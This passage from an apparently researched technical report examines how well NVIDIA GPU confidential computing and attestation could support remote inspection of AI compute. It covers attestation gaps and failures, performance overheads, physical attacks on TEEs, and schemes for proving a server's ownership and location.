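Gu and colleagues identified six routes by which data move between the VM and the GPU. On the routes they could observe, NVIDIA generally encrypts or signs message contents, but some of the information used to manage messages remains unencrypted in shared memory, including headers, queue positions and signals that a task has finished.

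A host can use this metadata to see when the driver sends commands, and may be able to repeat, reorder or drop some of them. Timing also leaks information, since large transfers through the GSP take measurably longer than small ones. The team judged the risk to be low for messages that report memory errors, because such errors are rare.

Gu and colleagues warn that these gaps could help an observer infer what kind of computation is running and, in some cases, interfere with it. The gaps do not directly reveal a customer's model or prompts, and the researchers add that the GPU's signature checks may still block altered commands. An attestation report would not reveal such interference, because it describes the GPU's firmware and configuration, not the messages the GPU receives.

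The largest uncertainty concerns CUDA, which handles the customer's data, model weights and programs. NVIDIA does not publish the source code of the CUDA runtime or of the driver component that works with it. The team saw CUDA request the right kinds of encryption key and inferred how it probably protects the data, but marked the security of this route as unknown. The study's best evidence therefore covers the supporting traffic rather than the data that customers most want to protect.

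The team reported all its security findings to NVIDIA. It recommends encrypting the metadata and making transfer times less revealing. The 2026 version still describes the gaps as present, and NVIDIA's August 2025 list of known issues does not include them, so it is unclear whether NVIDIA has fixed any.

### A modified driver that passed the GPU's checks

In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer describes compiling and loading a modified version of NVIDIA's kernel module while investigating another part of the H100. The GPU's driver measurements still matched NVIDIA's manifest, which the developer had assumed contained hashes of the kernel module.

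The GPU was working as designed. It measures the firmware that the driver loads onto it, and the developer had changed only software that runs on the CPU. Verifying that software requires the CPU's evidence. CENSUS reached the same conclusion and warned that a malicious driver could tamper with the encrypted session while the GPU's report still looked normal.

An NRAS token contains a driver version and a claim that the driver manifest's version matches. Given the measurement's name, a relying party could easily mistake these for proof that the driver is unmodified. The GPU can't inspect the VM's kernel, so a firmware update is unlikely to let it verify the driver. A customer has to measure the driver through the CPU instead, or use secure boot to restrict which drivers can load.

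### Sound GPUs that fail attestation

The mismatch at index 9 on Google's machines is an example of the opposite problem. Customers can clear it only by stopping the VM completely and starting it again. Google Cloud says restarting the operating system inside the VM does not help, and its notice still described a fix as in progress on 1 September 2026.

Google does not explain what index 9 measures or why fully stopping the VM helps. Doing so probably resets the GPU, or it may give the customer a different one. The customer cannot tell from the failed report which explanation is right.

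This fault looks the same to a verifier as a genuine security problem. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists incorrect settings, an altered device, altered software and harmful activity as possible causes of a mismatch. It tells users to reset the GPU, reload the driver and try again. If the mismatch persists, it tells them to stop using the machine and report the problem to the owner. This advice is sensible if the owner is honest, but attestation is supposed to check the owner.

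A missing manifest can also make a sound GPU fail attestation. In 2025, a developer considering an H200, the H100's successor with more memory, asked on NVIDIA's forum whether anyone had confidential computing fully working on one. The post, *H200 Confidential Compute Fully Supported?*, cited another user's report that NVIDIA's RIM service had no manifest for a particular H200 VBIOS version. A manifest for an apparently newer version had since appeared, but the one for the reported version was still missing.

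Without a manifest, a verifier can confirm that the GPU is genuine but cannot check its firmware. By August 2025, NVIDIA listed the H200 as supported from VBIOS version 96.00.D9 onwards, which appears to be newer than both versions in the thread. H200 owners could therefore solve the problem by updating, but cloud tenants would have to wait for their provider to install the update. NVIDIA does not say in its notes whether it ever published the missing manifest.

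NVIDIA recommends that customers avoid any version without a manifest and report the problem. An inspector would face a harder decision, because refusing every GPU running such a version would punish owners for NVIDIA's delays, but accepting them would let an owner choose firmware that nobody could check.

### Crashes and missing features

CENSUS's VM crashed when it used version 565 of the NVIDIA driver instead of version 550, which the setup guide specified. The newer driver caused kernel panics, which are failures that bring down the whole operating system. CENSUS advised customers to use only the specified version.

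That advice can conflict with good security practice, because customers normally install newer drivers to fix known flaws. NVIDIA's August 2025 release uses driver 580.65.06, so customers no longer have to choose between 550 and 565. NVIDIA does not mention the crashes in the release notes, and it is unclear whether it identified their cause.

CENSUS also could not turn on Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), a feature that divides one H100 into several isolated parts so that customers can share it. CENSUS could not determine whether Google's machine type, the hardware or the driver was responsible. The modes NVIDIA supported in August 2025 all assign whole GPUs to a VM, so MIG was probably still unavailable to confidential VMs.

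Some software fails only in confidential mode. In *cuFFT (libcufft) crashes on H100 in Confidential Computing (CC) mode*, a user reported that NVIDIA's library for Fourier transforms, a common operation in signal processing and scientific computing, failed at all four sizes tested. The same program worked on the same H100 with confidential mode off. Matrix multiplication, the main operation in neural networks, worked even with confidential mode on. This strongly suggests that confidential mode triggers the fault, but tests on one user's machine can't show how common it is. It is unclear whether NVIDIA has fixed it.

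NVIDIA fixed at least one hardware fault in version 1.7.0 of its firmware for Hopper servers. With version 1.6.0, a GPU or NVSwitch was more likely to disappear from the PCIe connection after a power cycle. A remote inspector comparing a server's reports with a list of its chips could have mistaken the fault for an attempt to hide a GPU.

### Dependence on online services

A healthy machine may be unable to complete attestation if an outside service is down. Intel's combined check returns no token when NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) is unavailable, and NVIDIA's local verifier still needs manifests and revocation data from NVIDIA.

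NVIDIA's *Releases* says the company moved NRAS to a more fault-tolerant platform in August 2024 and that this reduced error rates, but it doesn't give the rates before or after the move. Three releases between January and April 2025 fixed security vulnerabilities that NVIDIA did not describe.

Changes to the service can cause failures. On 5 August 2025, NVIDIA changed the required format for sending API keys and warned that the change was incompatible with earlier software. Users of its nvTrust tools needed version 2.6.2 or later. Ten days later, NVIDIA was due to start limiting requests without a key, so customers with outdated software could have had trouble whether or not they sent one.

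In its advance notice, NVIDIA said these limits would significantly reduce performance for anyone without a key, but did not say how many requests it would allow. In June 2026, Intel still described the key as optional and warned that requests without one might be throttled, which suggests NVIDIA had not blocked them altogether.

NVIDIA provides the free version of its attestation services "AS-IS", with no promised level of availability, under terms it set in January 2025 (NVIDIA, 2025). Customers may use this version only for internal testing, development and research. They need a commercial arrangement to use the services in production.

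Public records do not show how often NRAS has failed. NVIDIA's status page lists NRAS, the RIM service and the OCSP service separately. It records a 2-hour-40-minute incident on 10 June 2025 that affected the wider NVIDIA cloud platform, but the entry does not name any of the three services. Pingoru's *NVIDIA NGC Outage History*, an independent archive of the platform's incidents, lists 14 between July 2025 and April 2026, totalling almost 71 hours. None of those entries names an attestation service either.

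This is mildly reassuring, but a status page shows only the incidents its operator posts, and it would not usually record NVIDIA throttling a customer's requests. It is also unclear whether a failure in the platform's core services would stop customers from using their attestation keys, which they manage through the same platform.

The clearest account of an attestation outage involves CPU attestation. Phala, a company that hosts confidential VMs, lost Intel's quote generation service on one server for 201 minutes on the night of 29 August 2025. No VM on that server could obtain an attestation, and no new VM could start. Phala's *2025-08-29 prod6 attestation generation failure* (2025) attributes the outage to a network-related failure that the company's monitoring missed. Phala learned of the problem from a customer about 70 minutes after it began, and fixed it by restarting the service.

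The outage followed from the design that CENSUS described, in which the program that signs TDX quotes runs outside the VM. A provider can therefore cut off attestation, by accident or on purpose, without touching the VM. A tenant can withhold its data until the service returns. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors treat every missing report as a refusal, but an inspector who did so during this outage would have accused Phala of cheating.

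NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* lists key broker outages, GPU resets, firmware changes, and expired or revoked certificates among the events operators should plan for. An inspection agreement would need similar plans, which would specify how long an owner could go without producing a report and what other evidence could substitute for it.

### How often attestation fails

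Nobody has published enough data to calculate a failure rate. The public record contains only some of the failures and not the total number of checks. Customers whose checks pass have little reason to post about them on a support forum, and some who encounter a fault may restart the machine and never report it.

Small tests can miss faults that would matter at scale. If 100 independent checks all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. CENSUS does not report the number of checks, and it used preview machines from one provider. Google, Microsoft and other providers could publish results from their fleets, and NVIDIA could publish results for the requests that reach NRAS.

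A useful count of attestation errors would separate false alarms from missed detections. The faults at index 9 and in the H200 manifests are false alarms, in which a sound GPU fails. A missed detection, in which a GPU with altered firmware or settings passes, would be more dangerous, and customers would be unlikely to notice it. To measure how often this happens, testers would have to alter GPUs deliberately and record how many passed.

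Even rare false alarms would create work for an inspector. If an inspector checked 10,240 GPUs a day, the number Azure used in its 2026 training benchmark, and one check in 1,000 failed on a sound GPU (an illustrative rate), there would be about ten false alarms a day. Letting owners restart a machine and try again would remove many of them, but it would also let a dishonest owner blame a real mismatch on a known fault and restore the approved firmware before the second check.

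## Measured costs of running GPUs in confidential mode

Confidential mode barely affects how fast a GPU computes, because the GPU works on unencrypted data in its own memory. The slowdown comes from moving data and commands between the CPU and the GPU. Its size depends on the workload and the software, and published results range from no measurable loss of throughput to a loss of more than a third.

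### The encrypted path between CPU and GPU

*The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports tests of a B300, one of NVIDIA's largest Blackwell GPUs. With confidential mode on, matrix multiplication ran at 99.8% of its normal speed, but copying data to the GPU slowed from 55 GB/s to 11 GB/s.

The copies are slower because they pass through the encrypted shared buffer. In 2023, NVIDIA put the speed of this path at about 4 GB/s, limited by how fast the CPU could encrypt.

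Loading 70 GB of model weights takes 17.5 seconds at the encrypted rate of 4 GB/s, compared with 1.4 seconds at an assumed 50 GB/s without encryption. The difference would hardly matter for a service that loads one model and runs it for weeks, but a service that keeps switching models would be delayed at every switch.

Encrypted transfers between the CPU and GPU have since become faster. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a measured speed of about 10 GB/s on a B200, but gives 3.5 GB/s elsewhere without explaining the difference. Asad and Grunseid found that only about one CPU core encrypts data for each GPU at a time, so adding threads to a program did not help. Yin and Wang reached 34 GB/s by running several processes at once, each with its own secure connection to the GPU.

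Poorly adapted software can add more delay than encryption does. In confidential mode, the default loader in vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, took 287 seconds to load a 59 GiB model with 120 billion parameters. At 11 GB/s, the transfer alone would take about 6 seconds. Yin and Wang cut the loading time to 8.4 seconds by opening several secure connections in advance and using them in parallel.

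Commands also cross the encrypted path, and each one incurs a fixed delay however little data it carries. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds per command normally and 15.7 in confidential mode, a difference of about 12. The added time for each step of text generation is therefore roughly

added time = number of commands × 12 microseconds

In one test, each step needed about 185 commands, so the expected delay was 2.2 milliseconds. The actual increase was 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79. Software can avoid most of this delay with CUDA graphs, which record a sequence of commands so that the CPU can launch them all at once. In a synthetic test, recording the whole step reduced the slowdown from a factor of 2.41 to 1.04.

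### Hopper results from 2024 and 2025

Most benchmarks measure how fast a language model produces text tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes (unrelated to attestation tokens). Throughput is the number of text tokens or requests the system handles per second. Time to first token is how long a user waits for an answer to begin.

In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) ran three models on an H100 and an H200, using sample chat conversations. With one request at a time, the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, lost 6.9% of its throughput in confidential mode on the H100 and 8.8% on the H200. Its time to first token rose by about 20% on both. The largest, a compressed Llama 3.1 70B, had no measurable loss of throughput on the H100 and a 2.3% loss on the H200. Three of the five authors worked at the confidential-hosting company Phala, and a fourth worked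 at io.net, which helped fund the study.

Zhu and colleagues concluded that confidential mode slows larger models by a smaller percentage, but their largest model was also running very slowly. On the H100, it took about 400 milliseconds per text token, compared with 8 for the smallest model. Confidential mode added about 0.6 milliseconds per token to the smallest model, and the same delay would add only 0.15% to the largest model's time. If faster software shortened a large model's time per token, that delay would be a larger percentage of it.

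Two studies from 2025 show how much the slowdown from confidential mode depends on the workload. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) had one H100 serve three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with only one in GPU memory at a time. With confidential mode off, throughput was 45–70% higher and latency, the total time per request, was 20–30% lower. Turning the mode on therefore reduced throughput by 31–41%. With a 40-second deadline, the system completed about 50% of requests on time in confidential mode and 70% without it. Once loaded, a model processed requests at the same rate in both modes, so the slowdown came from loading.

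*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) tested one model, Llama 2 7B, on an H100 rented from Azure. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 4–8%, and the loss shrank when more requests were processed together or inputs were longer.

The study also compared the cost of generating a million text tokens on the confidential GPU and on Intel CPUs with TDX, using Google Cloud's spot prices (discounted rates for spare capacity). For small batches, the GPU cost up to twice as much per token, because the model left much of it idle. At 128 requests per batch, the costs were about equal. With batches of four, the GPU became cheaper once inputs were long enough. The comparison does not show how much extra a provider charges for confidential mode on the same GPU. Intel supplied hardware and funding for the study.

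### The 2026 results and the current position

Yin and Wang, who also work at Phala, found losses from 1% to 28% on the B300. The smallest loss was for a service that received requests at a limited rate and so had time to spare. The largest were for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token and make more small transfers.

One cause of the performance loss was a vLLM setting that copies the results of one step while preparing the next. Confidential mode makes the copies wait for one another, so the setting added work without saving time. With one 27-billion-parameter model, turning the setting off reduced the loss from 21% to 9%. Most of these figures come from single runs, so small differences between them mean little.

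*EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) reported throughput overheads of 35–63% for Llama 3.1 8B on an H200, whereas Zhu and colleagues had found less than 9% with the same model and type of GPU. Schambach and colleagues used faster, lower-precision arithmetic and short inputs of 128 tokens, so fixed delays probably took up a larger share of each step. The overhead fell as batches grew. Some of the authors work for Scontain, whose security software is part of the system they tested.

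*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, by Wang, Waqas and Smith of Mozilla (2026), tested two models on Google Cloud's H100 machine. Confidential mode increased time to first token by 22% for Mistral 7B and 28% for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and reduced throughput by 15% and 17%. (The paper gives larger percentages for throughput because it divides by the confidential figure.) The larger model lost more, contrary to the 2024 pattern, but it is a mixture-of-experts model and does less computation per token than its size suggests. In confidential mode, it also reached its maximum throughput at about 32 simultaneous requests instead of about 40, so a test under light load could understate how many GPUs a service needs.

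NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* advertises 98% of normal performance. In its tests of a 397-billion-parameter model on B300 hardware, throughput fell by 1.0–7.5% across 14 settings, and by 2% or less in only two of them.

Asad and Grunseid provide the best guide to the current slowdown, because they compared confidential and normal modes on the same server with identical disks and traced each loss to its cause. They work at Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the technology. On standard software, an 8-billion-parameter model on one B200 lost 34–39% of its throughput in confidential mode. At the highest load, time to first token rose from 259 to 409 milliseconds. Modified software, which moved the slow copies to a separate thread, reduced the loss for a 72-billion-parameter model to under 1% in most tests and 6.5% in the worst case.

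Confidential mode reduced the throughput of a 229-billion-parameter model by about 3% on eight GPUs and 1.5% on four. Blackwell GPUs encrypt the traffic between them, and using fewer GPUs reduces that traffic. Throughput fell by 14% when answers were 256 text tokens long but by only 1% when they were 2,048, because most of the encrypted traffic occurs while the model processes the question.

The table converts the results to the share of normal throughput lost, except for Schambach and colleagues, whose overheads appear as they reported them.

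| Study | GPU | Workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | H100, H200 | Three models, one request at a time | 0–9% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | H100 | Three models, repeatedly swapped | 31–41% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | One small model, kept loaded | 4–8% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Several models, default scheduling | 1–28% |
| Schambach and colleagues | H200 | One small model, short inputs | 35–63% |
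| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Two models, fixed request rates | 15–17% |
| NVIDIA | B300 | One very large model, modified software | 1–8% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Standard software, one GPU | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Modified software, long answers, four or eight GPUs | 1.5–3% |

Larger models, bigger batches and longer inputs usually reduce the percentage of performance lost in confidential mode, because the GPU does more computation for each transfer or command. Faster GPUs can increase that percentage. Yin and Wang found that the same workload lost about 10% on an RTX PRO 6000 and 26% on the faster B300, where computation took less time but the delays on the encrypted path remained.

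### The time taken by attestation

These losses occur whether or not anyone checks an attestation report. According to NVIDIA, attestation typically happens once, at start-up, and adds no delay to individual requests.

Schambach and colleagues timed 100 checks of a TDX machine with an H200, from collecting the evidence to receiving the result. The checks took 1.16 seconds on average. This is close to a best case, because the verifier ran on the same server and Intel's certificates were already stored there. The team also skipped one check of the CPU's quote, which its pre-production processor could not pass, and ignored GPU measurements that the verifier did not recognise.

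*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) reports that attesting a confidential VM on AMD's SEV-SNP and its GPU took an average of 8.3 seconds, using an attestation service reached over an encrypted web connection. Attesting the AI model took another 15.6 seconds. An inspector who wanted evidence of the workload would need a step like this second one, which would take longer for larger models because the system has to hash all the weights.

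Signing the CPU's report takes up very little of this time. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) measured about 4.4 milliseconds for one SEV-SNP report. Simultaneous requests queue, so the tenth took about 44 milliseconds.

Frequent checks would therefore take little of the owner's GPU time. Even if a GPU stopped work for the full 8.3 seconds every hour, it would lose only 0.23% of its time.

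### What permanent use would cost an owner

An owner who had to keep confidential mode on permanently could make up the lost throughput by adding GPUs. If the mode reduces throughput by a fraction L, the owner needs 1/(1 − L) times as many GPUs. A fleet of 1,000 would need about 31 more at a 3% loss and about 640 more at 39%. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with 15–25% spare capacity on H100 machines like theirs, then testing the actual workload.

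The owner's engineers can therefore affect the cost more than the hardware does. When Asad and Grunseid ran their tests, the main software fix was not yet standard in common serving programs, so a small company might pay much more than a leading AI developer to meet the same obligation.

The B200 drew no extra electricity in confidential mode, and the driver reserved only 700 MB of the GPU's 183 GB of usable memory. Engineers also lose the GPU's detailed timing and profiling tools, which they use to make software faster. An agreement might therefore have to exempt some development machines from confidential mode, and an inspector would then need another way to check what ran on them.

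### Training on one server and on many

GPUs must exchange far more data during training than during inference. In a common training method, each GPU processes different examples and calculates corrections to the model, called gradients. The GPUs then combine these before the next step.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, worked out how much encryption this requires. If n GPUs pass gradients around a ring, each exchange has 2(n − 1) stages, and every GPU encrypts one message and decrypts another at each stage. With k exchanges per training step, each GPU performs

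4k(n − 1)

encryptions and decryptions in total, each of which includes an authentication step. GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, needs 142 exchanges per step, so with four GPUs the total is 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704.

NVIDIA had not released a driver for this kind of training, so Lee and colleagues imitated the encryption with their own code. Training steps took 8.68 times as long on average with four GPUs, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL. Sending fewer, larger messages reduced the GPT-2 XL figure to about 3 times.

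Blackwell's built-in encryption is much faster than these results suggest. On eight B200s, Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode lengthened a training step for a 41-billion-parameter model from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds, or 13%. A mixture-of-experts model took 11% longer. The first model's slowdown reached 24% when it used lower-precision arithmetic, which shortened the computation but not the encrypted exchanges.

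All those GPUs were in one server. Between servers, data must pass through CPU memory instead of going straight to the network card. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 GB/s for confidential H100 machines, compared with 40 GB/s normally. At those rates, sending 30 GB would take 10 seconds instead of 0.75, a serious delay if the GPUs had to wait for it at every training step. Encrypting the network connection could slow the transfer further.

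TDISP could eventually restore a direct route, but the B200 system that Asad and Grunseid tested did not yet support it. Neither they nor the other benchmarks here measured traffic between servers. A developer could therefore reasonably object that nobody knows how much running permanently in confidential mode would slow its largest training runs, the ones that rules based on computing power are most likely to cover.

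## Physical access, location and the limits of the threat model

A threat model sets out which attackers a system is meant to resist. Intel's and AMD's exclude people who can open a server and tamper with it while it runs. GPU attestation has the same gap, because customers rely on the CPU's report to learn whether the driver that controls the GPU is sound.

### What the vendors exclude

Intel and AMD CPUs encrypt a confidential VM's memory, which protects it from someone who removes the memory modules and reads them later. *Proof of Cloud* calls this a passive attack and notes that both companies exclude active tampering with the hardware from their threat models. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues, 2025) gives probing the chip under a microscope and deliberately making it malfunction as examples of excluded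 attacks. Denial of service is also excluded.

Because the GPU depends on the CPU for isolation, the pair cannot resist a physical attack that defeats the CPU. Yet NVIDIA says on a promotional page that its technology protects applications and data "regardless of where the platform or workload is running".

For a tenant of a large cloud, the threat model's exclusions are reasonable. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control. An attack there would need help from several people, any of whom might disclose it. The post quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, as arguing that one whistleblower could destroy a provider's business. Denial of service is also tolerable,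 because a tenant whose machine stops working can take its data elsewhere.

An inspector can't rely on the physical security and commercial incentives that protect cloud customers. The guards work for the party under inspection, which can practise attacks on spare machines and take as long as it likes. A state that runs its own data centre has no customers to lose. It may benefit from denial of service, since the inspector can't use attestation to check what a machine is doing if it produces no report.

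### Two findings and the replies to them

In 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that someone with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment could defeat CPU attestation and pass NVIDIA's GPU attestation using a report from another computer.

Intel and AMD both responded on 28 October 2025. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a security announcement, says the research does not change the company's position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations for the same reason. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel also indicated that it could not fix the weakness in current CPUs by updating their microcode, the processor's built-in instructions. Servers already in use will probably stay exposed for as long as they run.

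Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, which would have deterred hobbyists and many small companies. At under $1,000, the equipment is affordable for anyone who can buy the server.

In 2026, researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that an attacker could divert some attested connections to a machine other than the one the client had checked, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The affected systems included Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp and Contrast, a product from the security company Edgeless Systems.

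The replies here were quicker and more practical. *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful* (2026), an Internet-Draft, records that in July 2026 the Confidential Computing Consortium archived its vulnerable implementation, the designers of the underlying protocol withdrew their draft, and Edgeless Systems published a high-severity advisory. Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* accepts the finding but blames one way of building the protocol, not the hardware or attestation itself. Anjuna has an interest in this reading because it sells confidential computing software, but the proposed repair supports it. In *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar proposes attesting the machine after the encrypted connection is set up instead of during setup. That design is still undergoing formal analysis.

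Unlike a protocol flaw, the vulnerability found in 2025 cannot be fixed by a software update on existing CPUs, so most of the work since then has gone into establishing who has physical control of the machine.

### What code runs, but not where

An attestation report shows what code a machine is running, but not where the machine is. Flashbots, a blockchain research company, points out that the attestation looks identical whether the server is in a large data centre or a garage. Tenants of a big cloud seldom notice this problem because they rented the machine from the provider themselves, but their own customers have to take the location on trust. Some blockchain networks let anyone with a valid report join, so a stranger with a server at home could qualify. An inspector's position is closer to that of these networks than to a cloud tenant's.

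In *Mind the Gap*, Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach use "Proof of Cloud" to mean cryptographic evidence that a workload runs on hardware in a known provider's infrastructure. This evidence shows who holds the hardware, rather than the geographical position that export controls are concerned with. The provider's software may be hostile, but the customer trusts the provider to keep attackers away from the hardware and to issue accurate certificates.

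Proof of Cloud gives a customer evidence of whether a CPU belongs to somebody they trust not to attack it, though it does not make the CPU any harder to attack. Intel and Flashbots have each proposed a way to provide this evidence, and Google has introduced a simpler one for its own cloud.

### Platform Ownership Endorsement

Intel's scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE), adds a signed statement of who owns a server. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, an Internet-Draft from Intel, specify the format. The process runs as follows:

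1. The provider installs a server, which generates a Platform Instance Identity (PIID), an identifier of 16 or 32 bytes.
2. The provider signs an endorsement stating that the platform with this PIID belongs to a named owner. Each endorsement covers one platform and has a start and end date.
3. A confidential VM on the server requests a TDX quote, and the evidence that comes with the quote contains the PIID.
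4. The verifier checks the endorsement's signature and dates, then compares the two PIIDs, which must match exactly.
5. If they match, the verifier reports the owner's name and the signer's name. The relying party decides whether to accept them.

Intel does not sign the endorsements, so they add a source of trust separate from the chip maker. The draft sets up no central authority, so the relying party has to obtain the signer's root certificate another way.

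Someone who extracts a key from a CPU at home gains little against this check, because the forged quote would contain the home machine's PIID, which no reputable provider would have endorsed.

Withdrawing an endorsement is harder, because the draft has no way to revoke a single one and Intel's tool gives each a default lifetime of five years. Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter periods. They also suggest signing the endorsements for each batch of machines under a separate intermediate certificate, so that revoking the certificate cancels the whole batch. The operator can also reset the server to factory settings, which creates a new PIID that no longer matches any earlier endorsement.

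Intel has released open-source tools for creating and checking endorsements. The Ritual engineer wrote in the post that they knew of no equivalent for AMD's SEV-SNP, the CPU technology in Azure's H100 machines.

### Google's public registry

In June 2025, Rezabek and colleagues suggested that cloud providers publish lists of their CPUs' identifiers. Google now does this for its TDX machines. Google's tutorial *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* describes two checks.

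The host check uses the Platform Provisioning ID (PPID), an identifier in the certificate that accompanies each TDX quote. A verifier looks up the PPID in a public registry. If the CPU is Google's, the registry returns the CPU's zone and the date Google last provisioned its attestation certificates. That date could be months old, so it doesn't show that anyone has recently seen the machine in that zone.

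The instance check ties the quote to one VM. Google hashes the customer's project number, the zone and the VM's identifier, and places the result in a register that the quote includes. The verifier recomputes the hash from the expected VM's details. A quote from another VM, even one in the same project, would not match.

Flashbots has already added Google's checks to its verification software, although it would prefer POE, which any hosting company could adopt. One advantage of the registry over a five-year endorsement is that Google can presumably remove a machine's entry as soon as it retires the machine. But the verifier has to either contact Google for each lookup or keep a copy that may be out of date.

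### Data Center Execution Assurance

POE and Google's registry identify the CPU but do not check the hypervisor beneath the VM. A malicious insider could run an altered hypervisor on an endorsed server and use it to infer what the VM is doing. The stronger version of Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), which Flashbots developed with academic partners, can detect the altered hypervisor.

DCEA relies on two roots of trust. Intel vouches for the CPU and the cloud provider for a TPM, the component that records measurements in extend-only registers. On a machine whose hypervisor the provider manages, the TPM is virtual. The VM obtains a TDX quote and a TPM quote, both containing the verifier's nonce. Both quotes include measurements of the same start-up, so their registers should be consistent. For example, TPM registers 2 to 5 and TDX runtime register 1 both cover the kernel and its start-up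 options.

Matching measurements don't prove that the TPM and TDX quotes come from one machine, because two servers running identical software produce identical measurements. A verifier has to identify the machine from the provider's certificate for the TPM and the hardware identifier in the TDX evidence. On a managed machine, the provider controls both the virtual TPM and its certificate, so the result still depends on the provider's honesty.

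The stronger version is for bare-metal servers, where a customer or third party installs the hypervisor. It adds a physical TPM and Intel's Trusted Execution Technology (TXT), which measures software as the server starts:

1. TXT measures the hypervisor, the virtual TPM's program and a small attestation agent, and records the results in registers 17 and 18 of the physical TPM.
2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while those registers hold the approved values. Altered host software therefore cannot use the key.
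3. The physical TPM signs a hash of the virtual TPM's public key, which links the key to the server's certificate from the provider.
4. The confidential VM places a hash of the same public key in its TDX quote.
5. The verifier checks both certificate chains, the nonces and the measurements, and confirms that all the evidence refers to the same key.

If a dishonest host forwards the TPM request to a different server, the reply is signed with a different key and fails the last check. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach also describe time limits on simultaneous challenges, which would reveal a long relay.

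Timing is unlikely to reveal a relay over a short distance. In the tests in *Proof of Cloud*, a physical TPM took about 0.55 seconds to produce a quote, and the time varied considerably. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so relaying a request to a server 100 km away and back adds only about 1 millisecond, too little to distinguish from the TPM's ordinary variation.

The whole check took about 0.6 seconds on a managed machine, and the virtual TPM's quote took half of that time. On bare metal, the steps take almost 2 seconds in total if they run one after another. Either delay is small for a check that happens once per session.

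Availability is a greater obstacle. Of the five cloud providers in the paper's survey, only Google offered everything needed for both versions of DCEA. Azure's H100 machines use SEV-SNP, which has no runtime registers to compare with the TPM's, so DCEA would not work on them in its present form.

The paper also formally proves that if a verifier accepts the combined evidence, the VM and the TPM are on the same physical machine. The proof assumes that nobody can forge a CPU's signature, but the 2025 attack made such forgery possible. A careful verifier would therefore also look for the CPU's identifier in the provider's inventory. *Proof of Cloud* recommends using POE and DCEA together, although its main reason is that POE identifies the fleet and DCEA checks the hypervisor.

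### When the provider colludes or moves a machine

If a provider endorses a server and then secretly moves it to a workshop where staff can open it, the server keeps its PIID, so it still passes the POE check until the endorsement expires or somebody revokes the signer's certificate. With the default lifetime, that could take five years. A dishonest provider could also endorse a server that had never been in its data centre, because the endorsement identifies the server's owner but not its location.

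DCEA would probably not detect the move either. The TPM, its certificate and the approved software all move with the server, and none of the measurements depends on which building it is in. The paper avoids the problem by assuming that sensitive keys are erased when hardware leaves the protected site. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach acknowledge that both schemes give only a snapshot and depend on the provider's inventory records, a notable concession given that both work at Flashbots.

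| Check | What a pass shows | Whose word it depends on | If the provider secretly moves the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| POE | The CPU is in a named owner's inventory | The endorsement's signer | Passes until the endorsement expires or the signer's certificate is revoked |
| Google's registry | The CPU is Google's, and the quote belongs to one VM | Google | Passes until Google changes the entry |
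| DCEA, managed machine | The VM and virtual TPM report the same start-up | The provider | Probably still passes |
| DCEA, bare metal | The VM and TPM share a server with an approved hypervisor | The provider, for the TPM's certificate | Probably still passes |

A commercial customer can still rely on the provider's fear of losing business. That protection is weaker if a government can order the provider to cooperate in secret, a danger the Ritual engineer's post stresses. In an inspection, the provider may be the party being inspected, in which case it would be vouching for itself.

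POE could be adapted to this situation because it allows the signer and the owner to be different organisations. An inspector could visit the site, record each server's PIID and sign the endorsements. If each endorsement lasted 30 days, a server that the inspector could not find on the next visit would soon stop passing. The inspector should also record Intel's Processor Registration ID, which a factory reset does not change, so that the owner could not reset an old server and present it as new.

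Someone could still open or move a server between visits. *Proof of Cloud* suggests that for hardware outside the cloud, a certifying authority could combine attestation with tamper-evident enclosures and records from intrusion detectors. This would provide evidence about the period between visits, but only if the inspector could trust the enclosures and detectors.

A more lasting fix would be a chip that can withstand physical tampering by its owner. One idea is that instead of storing the signing key, the chip would regenerate it from tiny physical variations in the silicon each time it is needed. Probing the chip would tend to destroy those variations. The Ritual engineer's post describes one such project as a four-year programme, so inspectors could not count on having this hardware soon.

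### Lists of approved CPUs

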